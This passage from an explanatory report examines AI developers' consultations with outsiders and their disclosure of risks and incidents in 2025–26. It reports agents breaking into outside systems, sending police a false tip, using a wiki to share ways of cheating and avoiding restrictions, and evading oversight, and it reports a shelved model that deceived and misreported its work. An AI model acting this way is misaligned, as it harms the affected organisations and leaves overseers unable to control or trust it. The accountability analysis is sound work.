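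Disney went further and negotiated with OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), it agreed to a three-year licence allowing Sora's users to make videos with characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, and it planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A company in that position can write its conditions into a contract, while an illustrator worried about losing commissions has nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

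In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, and the Disney agreement collapsed before any money changed hands. The Next Web attributes the closure to Sora's computing needs, which were vast compared with its revenue. Sora, the subject of OpenAI's largest known consultation of artists, lasted about 15 months, and the artists had little to do with its release or closure.

### Media Manager

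On 7 May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists and other owners of creative work identify their work and specify whether OpenAI could train its models on it. The company said it was developing the tool with creators, content owners and regulators. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* that OpenAI promised the tool by 2025.

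Media Manager would have given creators influence earlier than Sora's testers had it. A tester can ask for a better editing tool or a different watermark, but by then the company has chosen the training data. With Media Manager, a photographer could have kept her pictures out of the next model without needing an invitation.

Creators objected at once. According to Goldman, a musician complained on X that the offer did nothing about material OpenAI had already scraped from the internet. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI companies' use of creative work, who thought that most creators would never hear of the tool and that it would serve to defend "the mass exploitation of creative work" against their wishes. On this view, OpenAI was consulting creators about the details of an opt-out when many of them wanted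 it to ask permission first.

OpenAI missed the deadline and does not appear to have released the tool since. It had last mentioned the tool in August 2024, when a spokesperson said it was still in development. One former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", and could not remember anyone working on it. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), a blog post, quotes the remark. The former employee may not have known what every team was doing, but other people familiar with the matter also said the company rarely treated the tool as important.

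This is one of the few consultation-related promises that outsiders could easily check, because it had a date and a recognisable product. A general promise to respect creators' wishes would have been much harder to break. The missing tool may be no great loss to critics like Newton-Rex, who doubted from the start that an opt-out would protect many people.

### Voice Engine and the broadcasters

Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-copying model, is a harder case to judge because the company did not release it widely at first or explain what its advisers had said. When OpenAI promised in March 2024 to take feedback on the model from media, entertainment and other partners, it had already had the model for more than a year. The consultation could still affect the safeguards and the decision to release the model, but it came too late to affect whether OpenAI built it.

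The people OpenAI did name were using Voice Engine in their own work. Three doctors, Fatima Mirza, Rohaid Ali and Konstantina Svokos, used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the voice sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. The doctors could tell OpenAI how well the model served patients, but they were poorly placed to advise it on fake newsreaders or on actors who might lose work to copies of their voices.

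The testing partners could not imitate anyone without consent, needed explicit approval from the original speaker, and had to tell listeners that AI had generated the voice. OpenAI also added a watermark and monitored how the partners used the model. OpenAI presents the rules as its own and does not link any of them to a request from the media or entertainment partners, though an actors' union may have asked for these measures.

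In that later post, OpenAI wrote that small deployments were informing its safeguards and its thinking about how industries could use the model for good. It was still describing tests with partners, not a general release. Its caution could reflect having listened to people who feared voice cloning in an election year, but the company could equally have reached the same conclusion by itself, since its post cited the election as a reason for particular concern.

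Broadcasters had more say in the Partnership on AI's guidelines on AI-generated media, which the BBC and OpenAI signed in 2023. Signatories have since published case studies of how they apply the guidelines. OpenAI's case study describes how it marks images from its DALL-E generator as AI-made. The BBC's covers replacing interviewees' faces to protect their identities, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC's explains why it decided against using AI to conceal a news source.

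The two broadcasters' studies are useful to other journalists because they show that careful newsrooms made different decisions about similar techniques. They are less useful for judging whether developers consult journalists, because each broadcaster was deciding what to do with existing tools in its own programmes.

### The Expert Council and erotic chat

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is the best-documented case of advisers telling a developer not to release something. OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists its eight members, who came from psychology, psychiatry, child development and related fields. They included David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media, and Munmun De Choudhury, who studies technology and mental health.

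OpenAI promised regular meetings and said the council's members would advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It did not promise to follow their advice, and wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

OpenAI had already consulted several members informally before it introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. According to OpenAI, their feedback made the tone of these messages more caring and respectful. OpenAI has not published the wording from before and after the feedback, so outsiders cannot check how much it changed.

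Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X, without warning his own staff, that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to verified adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council had held its first formal session only the week before. It therefore had little time to advise as a body before Altman publicly committed the company, and any member who disagreed would be arguing against an announced plan.

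The fullest account of the members' advice is a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents and unnamed people familiar with the matter, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Members had already expressed strong reservations when they met the company's representatives for an update in January 2026. Around that time they learned that OpenAI was going ahead anyway. They were unanimous and furious at the meeting, and warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways into the sexual chats. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

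The warning about minors was well founded. OpenAI planned to keep them out with software that estimates a user's age, but at one point it classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, the software would have let through about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the software performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof.

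The company had scheduled the feature for December 2025 and then for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, citing other priorities, but made clear it still planned to go ahead. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding on the product.

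The reports disagree about whose opposition led OpenAI to shelve its erotic chatbot. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot amid rising safety and reputational concerns* (2026) describes opposition from staff and investors and does not mention the council. The Next Web mentions the advisers but suggests that the investors may have been decisive, because they saw little profit in the feature and considerable risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

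Engineers also had trouble filtering the models' output. They had trained the models to avoid sexual content, and when they added such content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* adds that the company was dropping "side quests" at the time to concentrate on its main products. Any of these pressures might have stopped the feature, even if the council had approved of it.

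The sequence of events suggests that the council's advice was not enough by itself. The council objected unanimously in January, but OpenAI kept the launch on schedule. It withdrew about two months later, after the technical problems had persisted and investors had complained. The advice may still have helped in unrecorded ways, since employees who opposed the feature could cite the council's objections internally, and each delay gave them more time. The research OpenAI promised also covers emotional attachment, one of the council's two main worries, although OpenAI's own staff had identified the same risk in internal documents.

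OpenAI has not abandoned the adult-content feature. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported in September that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in force. The council has so far got roughly the outcome it wanted, though it may have had little influence on that outcome.

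### Child-protection and mental-health groups in 2026

OpenAI continued to consult the council on less contentious features. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would soon let adults nominate a trusted contact. The feature is meant to alert that person if the user may be at risk of suicide, and OpenAI aims to have its reviewers check each case within an hour.

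OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* credits an impressive list of advisers on the feature: the council, the American Psychological Association and a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries. It also quotes praise for the feature, much as the company had published artists' praise of Sora. It would be more informative to know what the advisers asked for. A psychologist, for instance, might have wanted a longer delay before an alert or a way for the user to cancel it. OpenAI writes that experts "guided" the work, but readers can't tell whether the experts redesigned the feature or approved a finished one.

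The strongest case of 2026 concerns child sexual abuse material. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented several tools against it on 16 November and named the outsiders who had worked on them. OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit, to develop software that detects abusive images. Joel Scanlan, a researcher at the University of Tasmania, and two child-protection organisations, Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, helped write the warning that appears when someone asks ChatGPT for such material. The warning directs the user to specialist help, and OpenAI suspends the account for 24 hours.

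The image detector gives each picture a score to help human reviewers decide what to look at. In early tests before the announcement, partners found that it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, presumably compared with the tools they already used. Suppose the older tool flagged 100 images, of which 20 were abusive. The new one would flag 52 and still find those 20, so reviewers would look at far fewer innocent family photographs. The share of flagged images that were abusive would rise from 20% to about 38%, which fits OpenAI's claim that a flagged image was twice as likely to be abusive.

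This case comes closest to showing that consultation changed a product, because outsiders helped to make identifiable parts of it. OpenAI also gave the detector first to selected outside organisations, free of charge. But the evidence comes mainly from the company, and nobody has published the drafts that would show whose words ended up in the warning. The case was also easy in one respect, because OpenAI already banned this material and wanted to detect it, so its partners did not have to persuade it to give up anything valuable.

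An earlier product for young people had a much worse reception. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections and features for learning. Child-safety experts told Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, that the company had to prove it could be trusted before such a product was given the benefit of the doubt. In October Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, called the product an unacceptable risk. Its extensive testing after the launch had found failures in five key areas, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

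OpenAI's council included specialists in child development and young people's mental health. If they advised on the teen version, either they missed what Common Sense Media later found or OpenAI released the product despite their advice. The council's members have not said publicly which happened, or whether OpenAI consulted them at all. Appointing distinguished advisers therefore does not replace testing the product, preferably by people the developer did not choose.

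### Comparing the consultations

The six questions for judging a consultation can be applied to the four cases in which a developer consulted specific outsiders about a specific product. "Unclear" means that the question cannot be answered from the public accounts.

| Question | Sora's artists (2024) | Voice Engine's partners (2024) | Expert Council on erotic chat (2025–26) | Child-protection groups on abuse tools (2026) |
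|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did it take place? | Up to ten months before release, with a working model already built | Before any wide release, but more than a year after OpenAI first developed the model | Mostly after Altman had announced the plan | During development |
| Who chose the participants? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, apparently |
| What could they see? | A working version of Sora | Testers could use the model; for other partners, unclear | Updates from company representatives; beyond that, unclear | Partners could test the image detector |
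| Could they publish? | Only with OpenAI's approval, according to the protesters | Unclear | Unclear; their objections emerged through unnamed sources | Unclear |
| Did the developer pay them? | Mostly not, according to the protesters | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| What changed because of them? | Paying users could remove the visible watermark | No change that OpenAI has identified | OpenAI shelved the feature, but under several other pressures | The wording of a warning and the design of a detector |

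OpenAI seems to have chosen the participants in all four cases. That is understandable for a tool against child abuse, because few organisations have the expertise and legal authority to handle the material. It is harder to justify for artists, because there are many of them and they disagree about whether a video generator should exist. A union could have nominated some of the testers, and OpenAI would then have heard from people who expected to lose work.

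The outsiders had the clearest influence on details that were easy for the company to change. They affected a watermark setting and the wording of a warning, and the council's members had earlier affected the tone of messages to parents. Such details matter, since a badly worded alert about a suicidal child could do real harm. But when the advisers objected to the whole product, as with erotic chat, OpenAI at first went ahead. Voice Engine might be an exception if the media and entertainment partners urged caution and OpenAI agreed, but neither side has described such an exchange.

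The public knows least about pay, although this is the easiest question for a developer to answer. When OpenAI announced the council, it could have stated in one sentence whether members received a fee and whether the company could end their appointments at will. Both facts would help readers judge how freely a member could object, though members evidently objected to erotic chat quite freely in private.

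Their silence in public is a bigger problem. The council's unanimous opposition became known only because people familiar with the January meeting talked to reporters. Otherwise, the public would have seen OpenAI appoint eight experts in October and shelve a risky product in March, and might reasonably have concluded that the consultation had worked. By June 2026, OpenAI's page about the council listed six members. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were no longer on it, and the page does not explain why they left.

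## Which risk research developers publish and which they hold back

Outsiders can advise a developer only about dangers they know of, and the developer usually learns of them first. It runs the tests, keeps the records and decides which results to release. Any company will publish results that make it look good, so its candour is easier to judge from the unfavourable results it publishes.

### Anthropic's reports on its own work

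In March 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, an internal research group led by co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic wrote that the Institute had information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and would report candidly on what it learned. Anthropic also promised to engage with workers and industries facing displacement, and to let what it heard influence the Institute's research and the company's decisions.

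The Institute combined three existing Anthropic teams, which stress-test models, study how people use them and track their effects on the economy. Some of its research would therefore probably have appeared anyway. In May, Anthropic (2026) listed four research subjects for the Institute: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and the use of AI to develop more AI. The founding statement has no publication schedule and does not cover what happens if Clark's staff discover something that management would rather not disclose.

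Anthropic published its first Public Benefit Report in October 2026. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* describes a 20-page report with five "pillars". The paper takes its title from the first pillar, which states a goal rather than an achievement. In the report's foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, describes how people have used Claude to design proteins and to spot a rise in pneumonia cases in Burkina Faso. She also warns that malicious users could use the same abilities for biological weapons.

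The report does admit that Anthropic's safeguards still block many legitimate researchers, and that its process for giving verified users more freedom can take days or weeks. These obstacles matter to a biologist who can't get an answer, but few readers will think worse of an AI company for being too careful.

Comments from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could carry more weight than a foreword by the president. According to Anthropic, the Trust's five members have no financial interest in the company and can appoint and remove some of its board members, eventually a majority. Outsiders can judge the Trust's independence only by what it publishes or demands. The blogger Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report but had not done so. He thought it should at least request one next time.

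That Risk Report contains much more damaging material. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic also rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those whose goals differ from what their developers intended) as "low", up from "very low" in February.

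Outsiders could hardly have discovered the missing filters, so this disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes publishes findings that hurt it. In February 2026 it had earlier reported that two of its models, in some tests, knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study with a co-author at Anthropic, described leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments.

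A reputation for candour is also commercially useful, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in the same month it published the Public Benefit Report. Amodei had argued that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation helps outsiders hold it accountable. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies replied that nothing guarantees such a company will act in the public interest, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*.

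### Incident reports

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to report that agents had acted against outside organisations without permission, mostly during tests or training.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents dating back to April. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and reported four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company said it had told everyone affected.

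On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered less serious. Its models had submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on some public data. One had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic responded that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

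The October report hurt Anthropic by drawing criticism from the police and a public warning from the Trump administration. It also showed that the September search's "four incidents in 481 million transcripts" was not a count of everything that went wrong, because the search had not found these less serious cases.

OpenAI's main disclosure was its August 2026 report on the attack by its agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI published it alongside a review by outside investigators. The two documents showed that the attack was larger and more severe than OpenAI had first reported, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). One agent started the attack, and about 700 others joined in. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

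OpenAI also disclosed that agents had compromised part of its own infrastructure. The admission was embarrassing, but the company gave little detail about the compromise and did not let outsiders investigate it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that he found the compromise "much more concerning" than the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI was therefore most open about the intrusion, which Hugging Face had already made public.

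### The German wiki

Nine days after OpenAI's report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by the Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter, described an incident the company had not disclosed. Starting in May, OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, and used it as a message board to share ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents.

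Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Von Arx and Byrd's evidence is consistent with this. About half of the agents had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and the researchers saw OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly after the episode. The visits suggest that somebody at the company knew, but they don't show who decided to say nothing or why.

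OpenAI said before publication that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not been allowed to read. Its spokesperson added that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report. The spokesperson also said the company had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. The point about Hugging Face is fair, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't announce the German activity separately. Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

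Volunteers soon found more sites. Reuters reported at least ten, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. OpenAI's link to these incidents is less certain, because Fortune (2026) described the agents only as "seemingly built by OpenAI". OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), a machine-written summary, says that OpenAI has acknowledged failures of transparency, but this needs confirmation from a better source.

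The Next Web argued that OpenAI had been publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances. For example, OpenAI had disclosed that its new model Astra sometimes evades oversight. Such a warning is useful, but the owner of a small website can't act on it. The owner needs to know that agents have been on the site, and other researchers need to know how often such visits happen and how long the developer takes to notice them.

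Other developers may also have undisclosed incidents. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert who spoke to Reuters suspected this of the leading companies in general. The incidents volunteers have uncovered are a poor guide to how many each company has had, because volunteers can find public posts on a wiki much more easily than an intrusion into a private network.

### Disputes over suppressed research

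In three disputes in 2025, employees accused their companies of holding back research. The Financial Times reported in April that Google DeepMind had made its researchers pass more internal checks before publishing and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with rivals. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

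Delaying publication of a method for building better models is ordinary commercial secrecy, and people who worry about a race between developers may welcome it. Blocking a paper because it shows that a model is less safe than competing models would be very different, but a developer can use the same internal review to do both.

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, had told colleagues that his team was under pressure to act as an advocate for OpenAI. The company replied that it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research. Both accounts could be true, because a larger team can publish more papers and still avoid publishing unfavorable ones.

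Meta faced a dispute over the same kind of decision, though about virtual reality rather than AI models. Current and former employees told the US Congress that Meta's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on the dangers to children, the Washington Post reported in September 2025. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. That number would be more persuasive if Meta had also disclosed how many studies its lawyers turned down or altered.

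### Good reasons for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons for withholding information besides the danger of misuse. Records of a model's work can include private messages, and an organisation whose systems an agent entered may not want the publicity. Anthropic says it redacts its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers about its defences. The public benefits when attackers know less, whereas keeping intellectual property secret mainly benefits Anthropic.

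These reasons seldom justify complete silence, because a company can usually publish a summary. OpenAI could have announced that its agents had posted on an outside website without permission, and stated the months when this happened and any harm it caused. None of that would have helped anyone misuse a model. In October, Anthropic did roughly this. It described what its models had done but withheld the names of the organisations, partly because some of them had asked it to.

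Delaying publication makes sense when somebody can fix the danger. The developer can tell the affected organisation at once and the public after the repair, preferably by a date it announces in advance. In the German case, the site's moderator was already deleting the agents' pages in June. Once OpenAI knew what was going on, telling him would have helped him and revealed little.

When findings have to stay secret for longer, the developer can still show them to a trusted reader. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the danger that its models might secretly work against people (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues). The public version had redactions, but Anthropic also published a review of the report by METR. A reviewer who sees the whole text can tell the public whether the redacted parts would change the conclusion. Anthropic also gives the full Roadmap to its board, the Trust and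 all full-time employees, which makes it harder to hide a serious problem behind a redaction.

Developers can also share risk findings with competitors. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and each switched off some of its filters so the other could run its tests. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but two companies that exchange reports may both soften their criticism. The testing was also incomplete. Anthropic said its tools could not test o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model.

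### Cotra's case for open evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who took part in the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the debate about checking developers' promises has started in the wrong place. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most company claims about loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction) are too vague to verify or disprove. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developers. Companies publish alignment test scores, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

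On this view, an auditor who verified a company's safety claims today would mostly confirm statements that mean little. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to first produce much more concrete evidence, by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for ways to test them. She then wants them to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can disagree with their conclusions. She hopes the industry can eventually agree on common safety standards this way.

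She argues that law and rivalry make it hard for companies to exchange detailed information privately, so researchers at one developer learn about another's methods largely from its published papers and system cards. These documents often lack the detail needed to try the methods. Publication also brings in scientists outside the industry, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than the companies' employees from faster progress.

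Openness would also let people judge the evaluators. If an investigator spends a month inside a company and announces only that the risk is acceptable, outsiders can't tell whether the investigator was rigorous or just friendly to the company. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, applies this to her own organisation, METR. Its report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on methods but not the code or the prompts given to the AI systems that helped with the analysis. She accepts that limited staff and companies' trade secrets will always leave some gaps.

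Self-interest doesn't obviously explain Cotra's position, because METR might get more work if developers adopted her proposal but would also face more criticism. A better objection is that some important claims are already precise enough to check. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which also tests models, suggested several such questions to NPR, including whether a developer's agents have ever hacked an outside service or tried to undermine their own safety training. A company can answer yes or no, and an investigator with access to the records could catch a false answer. Cotra is right about broad claims such as "the risk is low", but checking whether a company reported a break-in doesn't require a science of AI risk.

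Openness also exposes developers to criticism, and the most open company faces it first. Anthropic was publicly rebuked over its October report, while a rival that had the same problems but published no report would have avoided criticism. This weakens the incentive to publish unless companies also suffer for staying silent, as OpenAI did when volunteers found the wiki. Cotra's common standards would help, because a disclosure would look less like an admission of fault if every developer had to make one.

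### What an outsider can measure

The time between finding an incident and disclosing it is the easiest measure of openness to calculate, but it requires three dates: when the incident happened, when the developer learned of it and when the public did. The approximate dates for the main incidents of 2026 are as follows.

| Incident | Happened | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it | Who told the public first |
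|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's intrusions during cybersecurity tests | From April | 23 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Claude's false tip to police | 18 July | Late September, according to the White House | 9 October | Police and Anthropic, on the same day |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; full report on 26 August | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents' use of the German wiki | From May | Some weeks before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters |

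Anthropic disclosed the intrusions a week after it began to find them, which is fast, but at least twelve weeks had passed since the earliest one. A company that rarely checks its records can still have a short disclosure time, because that time is measured only from when the company notices something. The time to detection should therefore be reported alongside it. For the false police tip, the two together came to 83 days, all but two or three weeks of which passed before Anthropic noticed.

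Regular reports can be slow to disclose events even when a company publishes on schedule. Anthropic (2026) recommended in a June 2026 policy paper that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. Its own August report covered events only up to 15 July. With a six-month interval and a similar one-month gap, an event just after the cut-off could go unreported for seven months, so separate incident reports are also needed.

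The share of unfavourable results is harder to use, because outsiders see only the published results. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests and eight (40%) have alarming results. If it publishes all 12 reassuring results but only two of the alarming ones, readers see two alarming results out of 14, or about 14%, and cannot tell from the report that six are missing. If the developer had listed all 20 tests beforehand, readers could count the missing results.

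Anthropic does something similar with the goals in its Roadmap, listing them in advance and reporting whether it has met them. One goal was to write an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic announced that it had finished the report and sent it to its leadership in March 2026, but the announcement does not include the report's findings.

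Outsiders can also ask whether a developer has published the data and methods behind a claim. Anthropic's statement that its October incidents had "minimal real-world impact" was difficult to check because the company did not name the organisations involved. In one case, a State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications and that officials had processed none of them because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. This supports Anthropic's description for those 20 applications. The public still has only Anthropic's word about the impact on the organisations that remain unnamed.

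## The record of models withheld, delayed or released anyway

A release decision is easier to observe than an unpublished finding. Anyone can check whether a model is publicly available, and a developer that holds one back usually says so and explains why. But a company may delay a launch for reasons unrelated to safety, or release a model even though its own tests raised doubts about the model's safety, so the decision alone doesn't show whether the company kept a promise to withhold unsafe models.

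The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It therefore published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion weights, and called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". No promise required OpenAI to withhold the full model, since its Charter only predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

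This approach is called staged release. A developer first gives a model to a few users or releases a weaker version, then widens access in steps. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Two recent graduates trained and published a close copy of the full model in August, so the precaution delayed public access to such a model by only about six months. Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any harm, because either a harmless model or a successful delay would explain the lack of misuse.

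### Three decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic wanted the organisations that maintain such software to fix the flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction. The case is therefore evidence that Anthropic was cautious, but not that it kept a binding promise.

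OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra did follow a published rule. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

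On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a file. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it found and used two other, previously unknown flaws.

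OpenAI released Astra that month anyway. It reserved the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to people who defend computer systems. The framework allows the release of a model rated Critical but requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

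Some of the evidence for that judgement is public. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

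Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters that scan conversations and applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky. Whether the safeguards were sufficient therefore depended heavily on these other measures, but OpenAI's announcement gave no comparable figure for them.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would itself attack systems it had no permission to access. The test used the hardest tasks from the exercise in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, with tempting targets placed around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, went for those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face attack, and Astra might still behave badly in a situation nobody has thought to simulate.

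In August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test Astra's capabilities. It mentioned civil society only in the last sentence of its statement, which was about deploying such models for everyone's benefit. Hospitals and small software companies would have had good reason to comment on how widely Astra's skills should spread, but OpenAI described no way for them to do so before the release.

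Four weeks after the Astra announcement, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

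The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes hard. Its faults may be related to that improvement, because an agent that tries harder to finish a job has more chances to overstep, but OpenAI has not said so. On 1 September the company had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so a good result for one model is evidently a poor predictor of results for the next.

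It is less clear which promise required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The thresholds in its framework concern severe harm, whereas Jain described a standard for honesty and obedience, apparently an internal one. The closest public promise came at the end of OpenAI's September announcement, where the company wrote of "a willingness to slow down" when its protections were not sufficient. Shelving the model was consistent with that promise, but the wording is so vague that releasing it with extra monitoring might have been too.

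### What the delays cost and what else may explain them

None of the companies has published an estimate of the revenue it lost, so outsiders can only compare the kinds of losses and the other motives that could explain each decision.

| Model | Likely cost to the developer | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|
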